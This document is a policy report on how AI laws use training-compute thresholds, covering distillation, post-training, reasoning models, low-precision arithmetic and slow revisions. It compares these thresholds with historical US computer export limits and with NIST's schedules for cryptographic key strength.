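When European legislators drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90–99% of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI's article on three problems with compute-based policies. More pretraining compute meant a larger model trained on more data, which fairly reliably made it more capable. Developers now also rely on distillation, synthetic data, reward models and post-training for reasoning. These methods can use a lot of compute and make models much more capable, but the rules often don't count the compute they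 use.

| Where the operations go | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counted | Counted |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted |
| Generating synthetic data | Counted | Not mentioned |
| Training the stronger model that generated the data | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Running the finished model | Not counted | Not counted |

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, shows why better bookkeeping only goes so far. Suppose a developer has a "teacher" model that took 2 × 10^26 operations and uses 200 billion parameters for each token. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, so a trillion tokens of training data cost

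2 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 4 × 10^23 operations

The developer then trains a "student" with 30 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens, including the teacher's trillion, which costs

6 × (3 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^23 operations

The student's training compute is 9 × 10^23 FLOP under California's wording and 1.3 × 10^24 under the EU's. Both are far below 10^25, even though the student learned from a teacher model that took 2 × 10^26. The EU's rule for synthetic data is more complete, but it makes almost no difference here because nearly all the relevant compute went into training the teacher. A law could add the teacher's compute to the student's total, but then any small model that learned from a frontier model's outputs would count as a frontier model, however weak it was, and the law would cover thousands of harmless models.

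Post-training causes a different problem. The laws do count it, but an operation used for reinforcement learning can add much more or much less ability than one used for pretraining. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) and 机器之心 report the figures Kaplan used to show how far the two have diverged. The scores are on Anthropic's internal index, and the two companies measure loss on different data, so losses are comparable only within the same company.

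| Model | Developer | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, yet o3 went on to score 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5's lower loss suggests a considerably larger pretraining run, but it scored 12 points below o3. A threshold based mainly on pretraining could therefore have covered GPT-4.5 and left out o3, the more capable model. But these pretraining comparisons are based on loss, and OpenAI has not published how much compute the models used. If o3's reinforcement learning took an enormous number of operations, a count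 that included it might have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5. Still, the figures show that by 2025 pretraining alone was no longer enough to rank models.

Some of o3's lead comes from computation it does when answering, which training compute doesn't include. Like o1, it is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs about 10^14 operations for a 500-token answer, and 10^16 if it first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning. This hundredfold increase gives the user a better answer to a hard problem without changing the model's training compute. A customer with a large budget can also run many copies at once, or try the same task repeatedly and keep the best result. How dangerous a model is therefore depends partly on who uses it and how much they can spend.

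Operations are also an inconsistent unit, because the laws count arithmetic on 16-bit numbers and on less precise 8-bit numbers equally. By Nesov's figures in the thread that backslashN started, older chips work about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic and Nvidia's new Rubin chips about 4.4 times as fast. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit on Rubin chips could therefore report about 4.4 times as many operations for the same training time on the same machines, without getting a model 4.4 times better. This also explains part of Nesov's correction for the Opus 4 models. The estimated hardware only halved, from about 50,000 chips' worth to 25,000, and the rest of the fourfold drop in estimated compute came from assuming 16-bit arithmetic instead of 8-bit.

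Counting is harder when one company builds on another's model. California counts later modifications toward a *frontier model*'s total compute, but a *frontier developer*, in the wording that the California Department of Technology reproduces, must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. This sensibly protects a small firm that makes minor changes to somebody else's huge model, but it also leaves a gap. If one company releases an open model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the result is a frontier model, at 1.4 × 10^26, but neither company is a frontier developer.

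### Staying below on purpose

Any legal threshold gives people near it a reason to stay on the less burdensome side. The scaling laws that made compute attractive to legislators also imply that a developer can stay just below a compute threshold and lose very little ability. If the scaling exponent b is 0.05, cutting a planned run from 1.2 × 10^25 to 10^25 operations raises the reducible part of the model's error by about 0.9%, and cutting a run in half raises it by 3.5%. The smaller run saves the developer money, and the developer could move some of its effort into activities that the law does not count.

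Kaplan makes a related point about limits on pretraining loss. Once a measurement becomes a binding limit, developers will make choices that distort it, even if none of them intends to cheat. If the limit covers only pretraining, he expects them to use smaller base models and much more reinforcement learning. He thinks this could be less safe because a flaw in one reward can teach a model bad habits. A compute threshold that left out post-training would have the same problem.

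There is no public evidence that any developer has kept a model under 10^26 FLOP to avoid regulation. Such evidence would be hard to find, because a developer could also end up with a capable model below the threshold just by training efficiently, and only internal planning documents would show the reason. Anthropic is unlikely to have done this, since it is asking for a lower threshold.

The incentive to stay below the threshold is also fairly weak at the moment. A large developer in California that has already trained one model above it avoids little more than some reporting by keeping the next one below. The incentive would be much stronger under the proposed MONITOR Act if the need for approval before release depended on compute. A company might accept 3.5% more error to avoid months of delay. So a threshold that works tolerably for reporting requirements could fail once legislators use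 it to impose heavier burdens.

### Corrections that arrive late

California's first review shows how quickly evidence becomes outdated. The law requires the Department of Technology to assess "recent evidence and developments", but the department said it would review only the public input that it received before 1 June 2026. Anthropic proposed a 10^25 threshold that June, OpenAI asked for a stronger law in August, and Kaplan and McCandlish published their statements in December, four weeks before the report is due. The department can still consider these on its own initiative, but people who submitted input before the deadline could not draw on them.

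Suppose a regulator sets a threshold that is exactly right for the evidence it has. If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of g each year and the threshold takes effect d years later, it will be too high by a factor of g^d on its first day. For example, if California's recommendation reflects the state of the art in June 2026 and a new statute takes effect in January 2028, 19 months later, the new threshold would be about 5.7 times too high for the ability it was meant to capture at g = 3, and about 38 times too high at g = 10. Legislators could instead base the threshold on the efficiency expected when the law takes effect, but that would require a forecast as well as a measurement.

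The review's own rules can also delay an update. The department must align its definitions with any in federal law, as far as this is consistent with the purposes of California's act. This spares companies from working with two definitions, but if Congress adopted 10^26 and then left it unchanged for five years, California's officials would have a legal reason to recommend keeping it.

### What a different number would fix

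Lowering the American threshold to 10^25 would fix the under-inclusion that Anthropic disclosed, at least for now. But efficiency gains would cancel this tenfold cut in about two years at g = 3, or in one year at g = 10. If the aim is to cover only the leaders, raising the threshold would also fix over-inclusion for a while.

Changing the threshold would do little about strategic behaviour, because developers would respond to the new threshold as they did to the old one. Legal delay is a procedural problem, and the remedy is to let someone change the threshold faster or to write future changes into the law in advance.

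Loss of correlation is the hardest of the five failures to fix. Legislators can fix some of it by changing what they count, for instance by including synthetic data or by treating 8-bit and 16-bit operations differently. But raising or lowering the threshold can't make a distilled model's training compute reflect what it learned from its teacher, or make a count taken before release reflect how much computation a user will spend afterwards. Heim and Koessler advised regulators in 2024 to update their thresholds and to complement them with other metrics. The growth of distillation and reasoning models since then has made adding other metrics the more urgent of the two.

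## What happened when the United States limited computer exports by speed?

The United States has already tried a legal threshold for computing power, and officials had to revise it repeatedly. From the early 1990s, the Commerce Department required a licence to export computers above a certain speed to many countries, because fast computers help engineers design nuclear weapons, submarines and aircraft. The rules measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which manufacturers calculated from a machine's design instead of by timing it on a real task.

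MTOPS measured a computer's speed, whereas today's AI laws set thresholds by the total operations in a training run. A computer running at 190,000 MTOPS, the highest limit the government set in this unit, would take about 1.7 million years to perform 10^25 operations. The legal problem was still much the same, because computers improved every year while the limit stayed fixed until the government changed it.

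### Seven increases

From 1996 the rules sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, could buy any computer freely, and Tier 4, which included Iran and North Korea, could buy almost none. Most of the argument was about Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

The table shows the speed above which an exporter needed a licence to sell to a civilian buyer in Tier 3. The first two limits predate the tiers. The MTOPS figures come from McLoughlin and Fergusson's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006), a Congressional Research Service report. The last row uses a new unit and comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), a Commerce Department rule.

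| Date | Licence limit | Multiple of previous limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS | |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | 7.7 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS (2,000 for military buyers) | 4.7 |
| August 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS (6,500 for military buyers) | 1.8 |
| March 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS | 1.6 |
| October 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS, now for all buyers | 1.4 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | 3.0 |
| March 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | 2.2 |
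| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | New unit |

The limit doubled every year on average between 1992 and 2002, but the increases were uneven. The limit stayed at 7,000 for three and a half years, then rose 27-fold in under three. The faster increases followed a promise in July 1999 to review the policy every six months.

### Why each limit went out of date

Ordinary chips were the first to catch up with the limits. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor ran at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, according to *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO. Manufacturers expected to sell eight-processor machines of about 26,000 MTOPS by early 2001, so officials set the limit just above that, at 28,000. By 2004 a new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, and many office PCs would have needed a licence under the 1996 civilian limit.

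The second reason was foreign supply, as American firms warned that foreign competitors would take any sale the rules blocked. This argument was weaker for the fastest computers than the industry suggested. Japan, the other leading exporter of very fast computers, sold no machines above 85,000 MTOPS to China, Russia or India in 2001, according to Defense Department information in GAO's *Export Controls* (2002).

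Clusters weakened the export limits more than either. A cluster is a group of ordinary computers that share one large calculation over a network. A Commerce advisory committee reported in May 1999 that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, two and a half times the limit the government adopted the following year. Linking the machines added only 10–30% to their cost. GAO concluded that the controls were ineffective because they applied to each computer separately and could not stop a country from buying many permitted ones.

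Clusters performed at most about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers, and they took a lot of skilled labour to run. A Defense Department study in October 2001 concluded that foreign clusters did not justify lifting controls on every class of fast computer. The State Department thought clusters could do the same work in the "vast majority" of applications, though sometimes more slowly.

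Buyers could also get around the limit in a simpler way, because the rules rated a computer as the exporter shipped it. A buyer could order a machine with four processor slots and only one processor, then fill the empty slots with chips that were not export-controlled.

### What Congress added

The 1996 rules left exporters to judge whether a customer was military, and in 1997 several fast computers reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a military user in China without a licence. Congress responded in the defence authorisation act for 1998, which President Clinton signed in November 1997. The act required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. If Commerce, Defense, Energy, State or the arms control agency objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence.

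The Clinton administration had warned that these notices could create a "bureaucratic logjam", but the Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers* pointed out that American firms were then exporting only about two such computers a week. The notices did catch some doubtful sales; a speaker at a U.S. House hearing cited a GAO finding that officials had demanded a full licence application in more than 10% of cases.

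The President could raise the notification level, but only after sending Congress a report and waiting 180 days. As set out in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*, the report had to cover three things:

- how far other countries could already supply computers between the old level and the new one;
- all the potential military uses of computers at the new level;
- what those uses would mean for national security.

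The wait applied to the notification level but not the licence limit, so the two numbers diverged. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) raised the licence limit to 28,000 MTOPS immediately, in October 2000, but the notification level stayed at 12,500 until 26 February 2001. By then the bureau had published its next rule, *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001), which set the licence limit at 85,000, so the new notification level was already out of date when it took effect.

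Congress cut the wait from 180 days to 60 in October 2000. If the right limit doubles every year, a 180-day wait leaves the actual limit too low by a factor of 1.4, and a 60-day wait by a factor of 1.1, neither of which is very serious. On the same assumption, a limit left unchanged from January 1996 to August 1999 would have ended up too low by a factor of about 12. It is hard to say how much of that gap the act caused, since nearly two years had already gone by when Congress passed it.

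The need for international agreement added to the delay. The United States coordinates its limits through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries (40 by 2006) that agree on common lists of sensitive exports. Members agreed to raise the limit in December 2009, but the President's report did not reach Congress until February 2011, according to the notice in Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*. Later rounds went faster. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) put an increase agreed in December 2015 into American rules nine months later.

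### Whether the increases were justified

Over eight years, GAO repeatedly criticised the government's reasons for raising the limit. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the 1996 relaxation rested on a Stanford University study that lacked evidence for its claim that exports of fast computers could no longer be controlled. The study also had not examined what countries of concern could do with these computers. The President's report on the increase to 28,000 MTOPS discussed 22 military uses, but a government-sponsored study listed 172 at speeds up to that level. GAO also found the justifications for the 2001, 2002 and 2006 limits inadequate.

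The 2002 increase is the most instructive case because it depended on a forecast. An industry coalition asked for a higher limit in August 2001. Defense officials said industry representatives had told them that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, running at nearly 190,000 MTOPS, would flood the market in early 2002. The President's report named ten companies that would make them. GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was producing such a server by May 2002. Some of the others had no plans to make one because they saw no software or customers for such a powerful machine.

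The Commerce Department had not formally studied foreign supply, and senior officials told GAO that they lacked the resources to do so. They had relied on meetings, company websites and statements from the industry. Commerce replied that its review had been thorough, but conceded that the market "may not have materialized as quickly as anticipated". It also argued that the act's tests were out of date because they ignored clusters, and quoted GAO's own 2000 finding that clusters had made the controls ineffective.

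The State Department gave a better answer. It accepted that the analysis had gaps but said they didn't change the conclusion, because the government could no longer control computers at these speeds. GAO and State also drew opposite conclusions from the fact that computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98% of the Defense Department's own military computing needs. GAO took this as a sign of how much the United States was giving away. State thought it showed how little the remaining controls could protect, because most military work already ran on machines that anyone could buy.

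The State Department was probably right that the old limit could not last long. But the act also required the government to assess what the country would lose by raising it, and the government never properly did so. Defense officials told GAO that a complete list of military uses might be impossible to compile, and that the market and the limits of control had determined the 190,000 figure. A regulator that sets a limit this way has evidence about what it can enforce but very little about what is dangerous.

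GAO also collected ideas for tying the limit to an outside index, so that each update would not need a new justification. Sandia National Laboratory described a scheme in which, every six months, the Commerce Secretary would identify which American processors had entered mass production and set the limit at a multiple of one processor's speed. Other experts suggested requiring a licence for any computer fast enough to rank among the world's 500 most powerful. Both schemes would have made the threshold relative, but a government official objected that Sandia's index had no connection with national security.

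### Changing the unit

The Commerce Department did not replace MTOPS until 2006, although the Stanford study, which it had commissioned with the Defense Department, had called it a poor measure in 1995. Officials, companies and academics who met in December 1997 found that a machine's real performance could differ from its MTOPS rating by a factor of two. They still thought MTOPS usable for single machines, but recommended re-examining any measure every two years.

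MTOPS depended heavily on a processor's clock speed. It did not measure how quickly a machine could fetch data from memory or pass results between processors, which often determines how fast a large calculation runs. It also counted arithmetic on short, imprecise numbers, which cheap chips could by then do very quickly to process video and sound. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, counting this arithmetic could double an ordinary computer's apparent ability to do scientific work.

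The replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance, counts only arithmetic on numbers of at least 64 bits and weights it by type of processor. In simplified form it is

APP = 0.9 × vector speed + 0.3 × non-vector speed

with both speeds in trillions of operations per second. Vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, were common in specialised supercomputers that the government most wanted to control. Under the limit of 0.75, a vector machine needed a licence above about 0.83 trillion operations per second and an ordinary one only above 2.5 trillion. Officials called the 0.3 "a rough approximation". It allowed them to free commodity clusters while keeping control of the specialised machines, but a weight like this is only as good as the current view of which designs matter.

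The 1998 act caused part of the delay because it named MTOPS as the unit. The Commerce Department told GAO in 2002 that it could not drop MTOPS without a change in the law, and the United States had used the same argument against a European proposal to abolish the MTOPS limit for fast computers. The State Department added that the other Wassenaar members would never accept a measure based on adjusted floating-point speed, but they accepted one in December 2005. The executive branch then adopted it by rule after a report to Congress, although the act still refers to MTOPS.

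Some outdated speed levels also remained in the rules. In the 2006 notice, officials admitted that they had "repeatedly overlooked" a level of 500 MTOPS in a section on licence processing while they raised the main limit several times. Another provision still had a level of 6 MTOPS, roughly the speed of an Intel 386 chip from the 1980s, which officials converted to 0.00001 weighted teraflops. If several laws or agencies copy a compute threshold, outdated copies could similarly remain after the original is updated.

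### Limits that moved the other way

The export limits rose because officials based them on which computers they could still control, which is close to the aim of keeping AI regulation on a few leading developers. This approach did not keep dangerous abilities out of reach. Work on simulating nuclear blasts used computers of roughly 10,000 to 21,000 MTOPS, according to figures in McLoughlin and Fergusson. A civilian buyer in Russia or China needed a licence to get such a machine in 1996 but no longer needed one by the end of 2000. The machine was still as useful to a weapons designer, though a designer would also have needed secret data from real nuclear tests.

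To keep the same military uses under control, the government would have had to keep the speed limit roughly constant, or lower it as software improved. At g = 3, an AI threshold that starts at 10^25 operations would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10^20 after ten years, which a single A100 chip could perform in less than a week at its rated speed. A regulator who kept lowering the threshold would therefore face the same problem that drove the export limits upward, since nobody can supervise everyone who owns an ordinary computer.

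Computer makers wanted higher limits, so they asked for reviews and supplied the forecasts, but most companies that a lower AI threshold would newly cover have little reason to ask for a review. The waiting period in the 1998 act delayed looser limits, whereas a similar wait before lowering an AI threshold would leave newly dangerous models uncovered for longer.

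## How do cryptographers set and revise security levels?

Cryptographers try to announce years ahead when a given key length will stop being secure enough, whereas American export officials usually raised their limit on computer speed after ordinary computers had exceeded it. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, sets the timetable. NIST rates each approved algorithm by how much work an attacker would need to break it, requires a minimum rating for government use, and raises that minimum every decade or two.

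### Keys and bits

Encryption scrambles a message with a key, which is a string of bits (zeros and ones). In symmetric encryption, the sender and receiver share one secret key. The standard symmetric algorithm is AES (the Advanced Encryption Standard), whose keys are 128, 192 or 256 bits long. Anyone who intercepts a message can attempt a brute-force search, trying one key after another until readable text comes out. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys.

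Security strength extends this idea to all kinds of cryptography. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, a NIST draft (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024), defines an algorithm as having s bits of security strength if an attacker needs 2^s operations "of some kind" to break it, and describes this as a rough measure. One operation may be a single trial decryption or a step in a long calculation, so 2^80 operations are not equivalent to 2^80 FLOP.

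The table shows how long an attacker with a million machines, each testing a trillion keys a second, would take to try every key. On average, the attacker would find the right key in half that time.

| Security strength | Number of keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10^24 | 14 days |
| 112 bits | 5.2 × 10^33 | 165 million years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 11 trillion years |

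If attackers' computers become twice as fast, every key loses one bit of its margin. Moving from 80 to 112 bits therefore makes up for 32 doublings in speed.

### Why a 2048-bit RSA key counts as only 112 bits

NIST rates AES-128 at 128 bits because, after 25 years of public attempts to break it, nobody has found an attack much faster than trying all the keys. RSA keys have to be much longer than AES keys for the same strength, because known attacks on RSA are far faster than trying all the keys.

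RSA is a form of public-key cryptography, in which each user has two linked keys, one public and one private. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message or check a digital signature, but decrypting or signing requires the private key. A web browser uses such methods to check a site's identity and to agree with the site on a new AES key. An RSA public key contains a number that the owner made by multiplying two secret primes. In RSA-2048 that number is 2,048 bits long, or about 617 decimal digits, and anyone who finds the two primes can calculate the private key.

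The attacker therefore has to factor one number, which takes vastly less work than trying 2^2048 keys. The best known method on ordinary computers is the number field sieve. Barker and Roginsky (2019), in *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths*, refer readers with unusual key lengths to a formula in NIST's guidance for testing cryptographic products. It estimates strength from the sieve's running time, where L is the length of the RSA number in bits:

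strength ≈ [1.923 × ∛(L ln 2) × ∛((ln(L ln 2))²) − 4.69] / ln 2

For a 2,048-bit key (L = 2048), L ln 2 is about 1,420. The two cube roots are 11.24 and 3.75, the bracket comes to 76.3, and the strength is 110 bits, which NIST treats as 112. Doubling the key length to 4,096 bits raises the strength only to about 150 bits.

Elliptic-curve cryptography, the other common public-key method, uses shorter keys because the number field sieve does not work on it. The best general attack takes about as many steps as the square root of the number of possible keys, so the strength in bits is about half the key length.

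Special Publication (SP) 800-57 Part 1, NIST's general guide to managing keys, sets out which key lengths are equivalent.

| Security strength | Symmetric algorithm | RSA key | Elliptic-curve key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 bits | Two-key Triple DES | 1,024 bits | 160 bits |
| 112 bits | Three-key Triple DES | 2,048 bits | 224 bits |
| 128 bits | AES-128 | 3,072 bits | 256 bits |
| 192 bits | AES-192 | 7,680 bits | 384 bits |
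| 256 bits | AES-256 | 15,360 bits | 512 bits |

Designers need these equivalences because a system is only as strong as its weakest part. A digital signature, for example, depends on both a key and a hash function, which condenses the document into a short fingerprint before the user signs it. If a 3,072-bit RSA key is used with a hash function that has 112 bits of strength, the signature has 112 bits of strength.

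The ratings depend on the best known attack. Moody (2024), *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, opened a public discussion on NIST's mailing list (the number in the title is a slip for 8547). Mike Ounsworth, a security engineer, warned there that a big advance in the number field sieve would lower the rating of every RSA key at once, so a rule written in bits is "a moving goalpost". This is arguably an advantage, because NIST could keep its minimum at 112 bits and change only the RSA key length that satisfies it.

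### Four grades, and different rules for old data

A second publication, SP 800-131A, turns the ratings into instructions. NIST first issued it in January 2011 and revised it in 2015 and 2019. Barker and Roginsky (2024), in *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths*, the draft of the next revision, define four grades:

- *Acceptable*: NIST approves the algorithm and key length, provided that users follow its guidance.
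- *Deprecated*: users may continue, but there is some risk, and the owner of the data must decide whether to accept it.
- *Disallowed*: users may no longer use the algorithm or key length for the stated purpose.
- *Legacy use*: users may only process information that they have already protected, for example by decrypting an old file.

NIST can allow a key for one use and disallow it for another. Agencies may not sign a new document with a 1,024-bit RSA key, but they may use one to check an old signature. Without this exception, they would lose access to their own archives as soon as NIST disallowed an algorithm.

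The exception is riskier for signatures than for encryption. Refusing to decrypt an old file doesn't protect it, because an attacker who copied it years ago can still decrypt that copy. Barker and Roginsky advise agencies to tell the user that the contents may no longer be secret, and to replace any passwords or keys in the file. With an old signature, someone might act on a forgery, so software should treat weak signatures as invalid, or at least show a warning, unless there is other evidence, such as a local log, that nobody altered the signature before its grade changed.

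Data that must stay secret for a long time needs stronger protection well before the official date for raising the security level. In their 2019 revision, Barker and Roginsky give the example of data that must stay secret for 15 years. At the time, NIST planned to require 128 bits after 2030, so 112 bits had been too weak for encrypting such data since the end of 2015.

### The move from 80 bits to 112

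When NIST first published SP 800-57 Part 1 in 2005, it planned to stop accepting 80-bit security after 2010 and 112-bit security after 2030. But in January 2011 it published SP 800-131A, which classed signing with 1,024-bit RSA keys as "deprecated" but let agencies continue until the end of 2013. The 112-bit minimum took full effect in 2014, three years later than planned.

The middle grade let NIST officially warn users in 2011 that 80 bits was too weak without making them switch off systems they had not yet replaced. The postponement also allowed three more years of weak signatures, and the data's owners had to judge that risk for themselves.

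NIST can also retire an algorithm early. Triple DES, an older symmetric algorithm, has 112-bit strength in its three-key form, but its short blocks make it unsafe for large amounts of data, a flaw that key length does not measure. In 2017, NIST announced a plan to retire it. NIST added the dates to SP 800-131A in 2019 and has disallowed the algorithm for new encryption since the start of 2024, seven years before the general deadline for 112-bit symmetric algorithms.

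### One transition instead of two

The next step was supposed to raise the minimum security level to 128 bits from 1 January 2031, moving RSA users from 2,048-bit to 3,072-bit keys.

Quantum computers complicated this plan because a large enough one could run Shor's algorithm, which factors large numbers quickly and also breaks elliptic curves, so a somewhat longer key would give little extra protection. Nobody is known to have built such a machine, but an attacker can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once one exists. Moody and colleagues explain the urgency with Mosca's theorem. If data must stay secret for X years and replacing the cryptography takes Y years, an organisation is too late once X + Y exceeds Z, the number of years until the machine arrives. They note that getting from a new standard to full use has historically taken 10 to 20 years. If X and Y are both 10, an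 organisation starting today would be safe only if the machine were at least 20 years away.

In August 2024 NIST published its first three standards for post-quantum cryptography, public-key methods designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. Under its earlier plan, agencies would have had to replace RSA-2048 with RSA-3072 by 2031, then switch to a post-quantum algorithm a few years later. In October 2024 Barker and Roginsky proposed that public-key algorithms with 112 bits of strength be deprecated after 2030 instead of disallowed, so that users could move directly to post-quantum methods. They reasoned that these algorithms did not seem to be in imminent danger, so an intermediate upgrade would be wasted effort.

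NIST had a better justification for this postponement than for the one in 2011. The delay relies on RSA-2048 remaining secure for several years longer than NIST originally planned. Barker and Roginsky wrote that NIST will require 128 bits after all if attacks on 112-bit public-key algorithms become viable. They also advised prudent users to consider moving to 128 bits on the old schedule.

For symmetric algorithms and hash functions, NIST kept the original date. Known quantum attacks weaken them much less, so AES-128 remains allowed, while 112-bit versions will be disallowed after 2030. In the mailing-list discussion, the cryptographer Paulo Barreto pointed out that elliptic-curve signatures at the 112-bit level use hash functions of the same strength, so NIST would disallow a component of these signatures in 2030 but only deprecate the signatures themselves.

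### The 2030 and 2035 dates

*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), NIST's Internal Report (IR) 8547, sets out the post-quantum timetable. NIST published a draft in November 2024 and the final report in October 2026. The 2035 date comes from a 2022 national security memorandum, which made that year the main target for federal systems to finish the transition. NIST did not derive it from an estimate of when a quantum computer will break RSA.

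| Public-key algorithm | Plan before 2024 | IR 8547 draft, 2024 | IR 8547 final, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048 and others at 112 bits | Disallowed after 2030 | Deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 | Deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 |
| RSA-3072, 256-bit elliptic curves and stronger | No fixed end date | Acceptable until 2035, then disallowed | Deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 |

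The final report is stricter for the stronger keys, and now deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030, according to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026). The final deadline is still the end of 2035, as EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) confirms. On the day the draft came out, Mike Gardiner wrote to the mailing list that it seemed odd to treat an algorithm as acceptable until a few months before banning it, and asked why NIST didn't deprecate them all in 2030 or 2033. The final report uses 2030, though his comment may not have been the reason.

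The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein asked in a comment whether a ban on elliptic curves would cover hybrids that contain them. Hybrids combine an old algorithm with a post-quantum one so that an attacker has to break both. Andrew Regenscheid, one of the NIST authors, replied that the ban would not cover a hybrid that stays secure even if only its approved part does. Ivezic reports that the final version confirms a way to test and approve hybrid key exchange.

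Ounsworth had noticed a more serious gap in the draft, which gave NIST no way to bring the dates forward if quantum computing advanced faster than expected. The need to do so soon arose for a different reason. On 2 December 2026, *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported a warning from US security agencies that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The next day, 37 days after the final report came out, NIST (2026) told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), NIST also promised a faster deprecation timetable soon and is reassessing whether its current quantum-vulnerable standards are adequate.

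### Slow drafts and long notice

NIST normally publishes a draft, invites public comments, publishes them and then issues a final version. The comment period was about six weeks for Revision 3 of SP 800-131A and two months for IR 8547. But IR 8547 took 23 months to go from draft to final version, and Revision 3, drafted in October 2024, was still unfinished in mid-2026. Revision 2, from March 2019, was still in force then, according to Encryption Consulting, a security firm.

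The draft of NIST's general guide, SP 800-57 Part 1 Revision 6 (Barker and Barker, 2025), published on 5 December 2025, removes the time frames and refers readers to SP 800-131A. It was still a draft when comments closed on 5 February 2026. Keeping the dates in one place should prevent the two documents from contradicting each other. But if NIST finishes the general guide before it revises SP 800-131A, the guide will refer readers to a 2019 timetable that explicitly leaves the 128-bit transition to a later revision.

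A two-year drafting process does little harm when manufacturers have 10 or 20 years' notice, because they can plan around the date in the draft. But such a slow process is a poor way to respond to a sudden discovery.

### Who has to comply

NIST's rules on algorithms apply to US federal agencies when they protect sensitive but unclassified information. Many private organisations follow them voluntarily. One reason is that vendors that want to sell to the government build their cryptographic products to pass NIST's validation programme.

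The President and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set the binding deadlines for the move to post-quantum cryptography. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order of 22 June, requires the most valuable and sensitive federal systems to use post-quantum methods for agreeing on keys by the end of 2030 and for digital signatures by the end of 2031. Keys come first because attackers can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once they have a capable quantum computer, whereas they can't use one to forge signatures until it exists. The order also requires procurement officials to propose a rule by 19 December 2026 that would make certain contractors comply with NIST's standards by the end of 2030.

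Two days after the order, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), a memorandum from OMB's director, gave agencies 120 days to submit a plan and until 2035 to move their remaining systems. The order therefore moved the deadline from 2035 to 2030 for only some federal systems, not for all of them as news reports said. The memorandum also told agencies to align their plans with IR 8547 "or successor document". This wording should let NIST revise the technical timetable without waiting for a new memorandum, although NIST cannot relax the dates in the President's order.

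The National Security Agency (NSA) sets separate rules for military and intelligence systems, with deadlines based on purchase date. From 1 January 2027, new equipment for these systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). A purchasing deadline acts earlier than a ban on use by stopping agencies from buying equipment they would soon have to replace.

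### Germany's yearly guideline

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, the BSI, revises its main cryptographic guideline, TR-02102, about once a year and makes recommendations only several years ahead. It raised its minimum security level from 100 to 120 bits in 2023 and now recommends RSA keys of at least 3,000 bits, while NIST will accept 2,048-bit keys until the end of 2030. Organisations that followed the BSI have therefore spent money on an intermediate move to longer RSA keys, which NIST decided to skip. They will have to replace their keys again, but they depend less on RSA-2048 staying secure.

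The BSI publishes a new edition of its guidance every year, so it can regularly respond to new attacks. NIST has to start a special revision to do the same, and its last final edition of SP 800-131A dates from 2019. But NIST's long schedule is more useful to a company designing a satellite or a medical device today, because the company needs to know whether regulators will still accept its cryptography in 15 years.

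## How well have forecasts of cryptographic strength held up?

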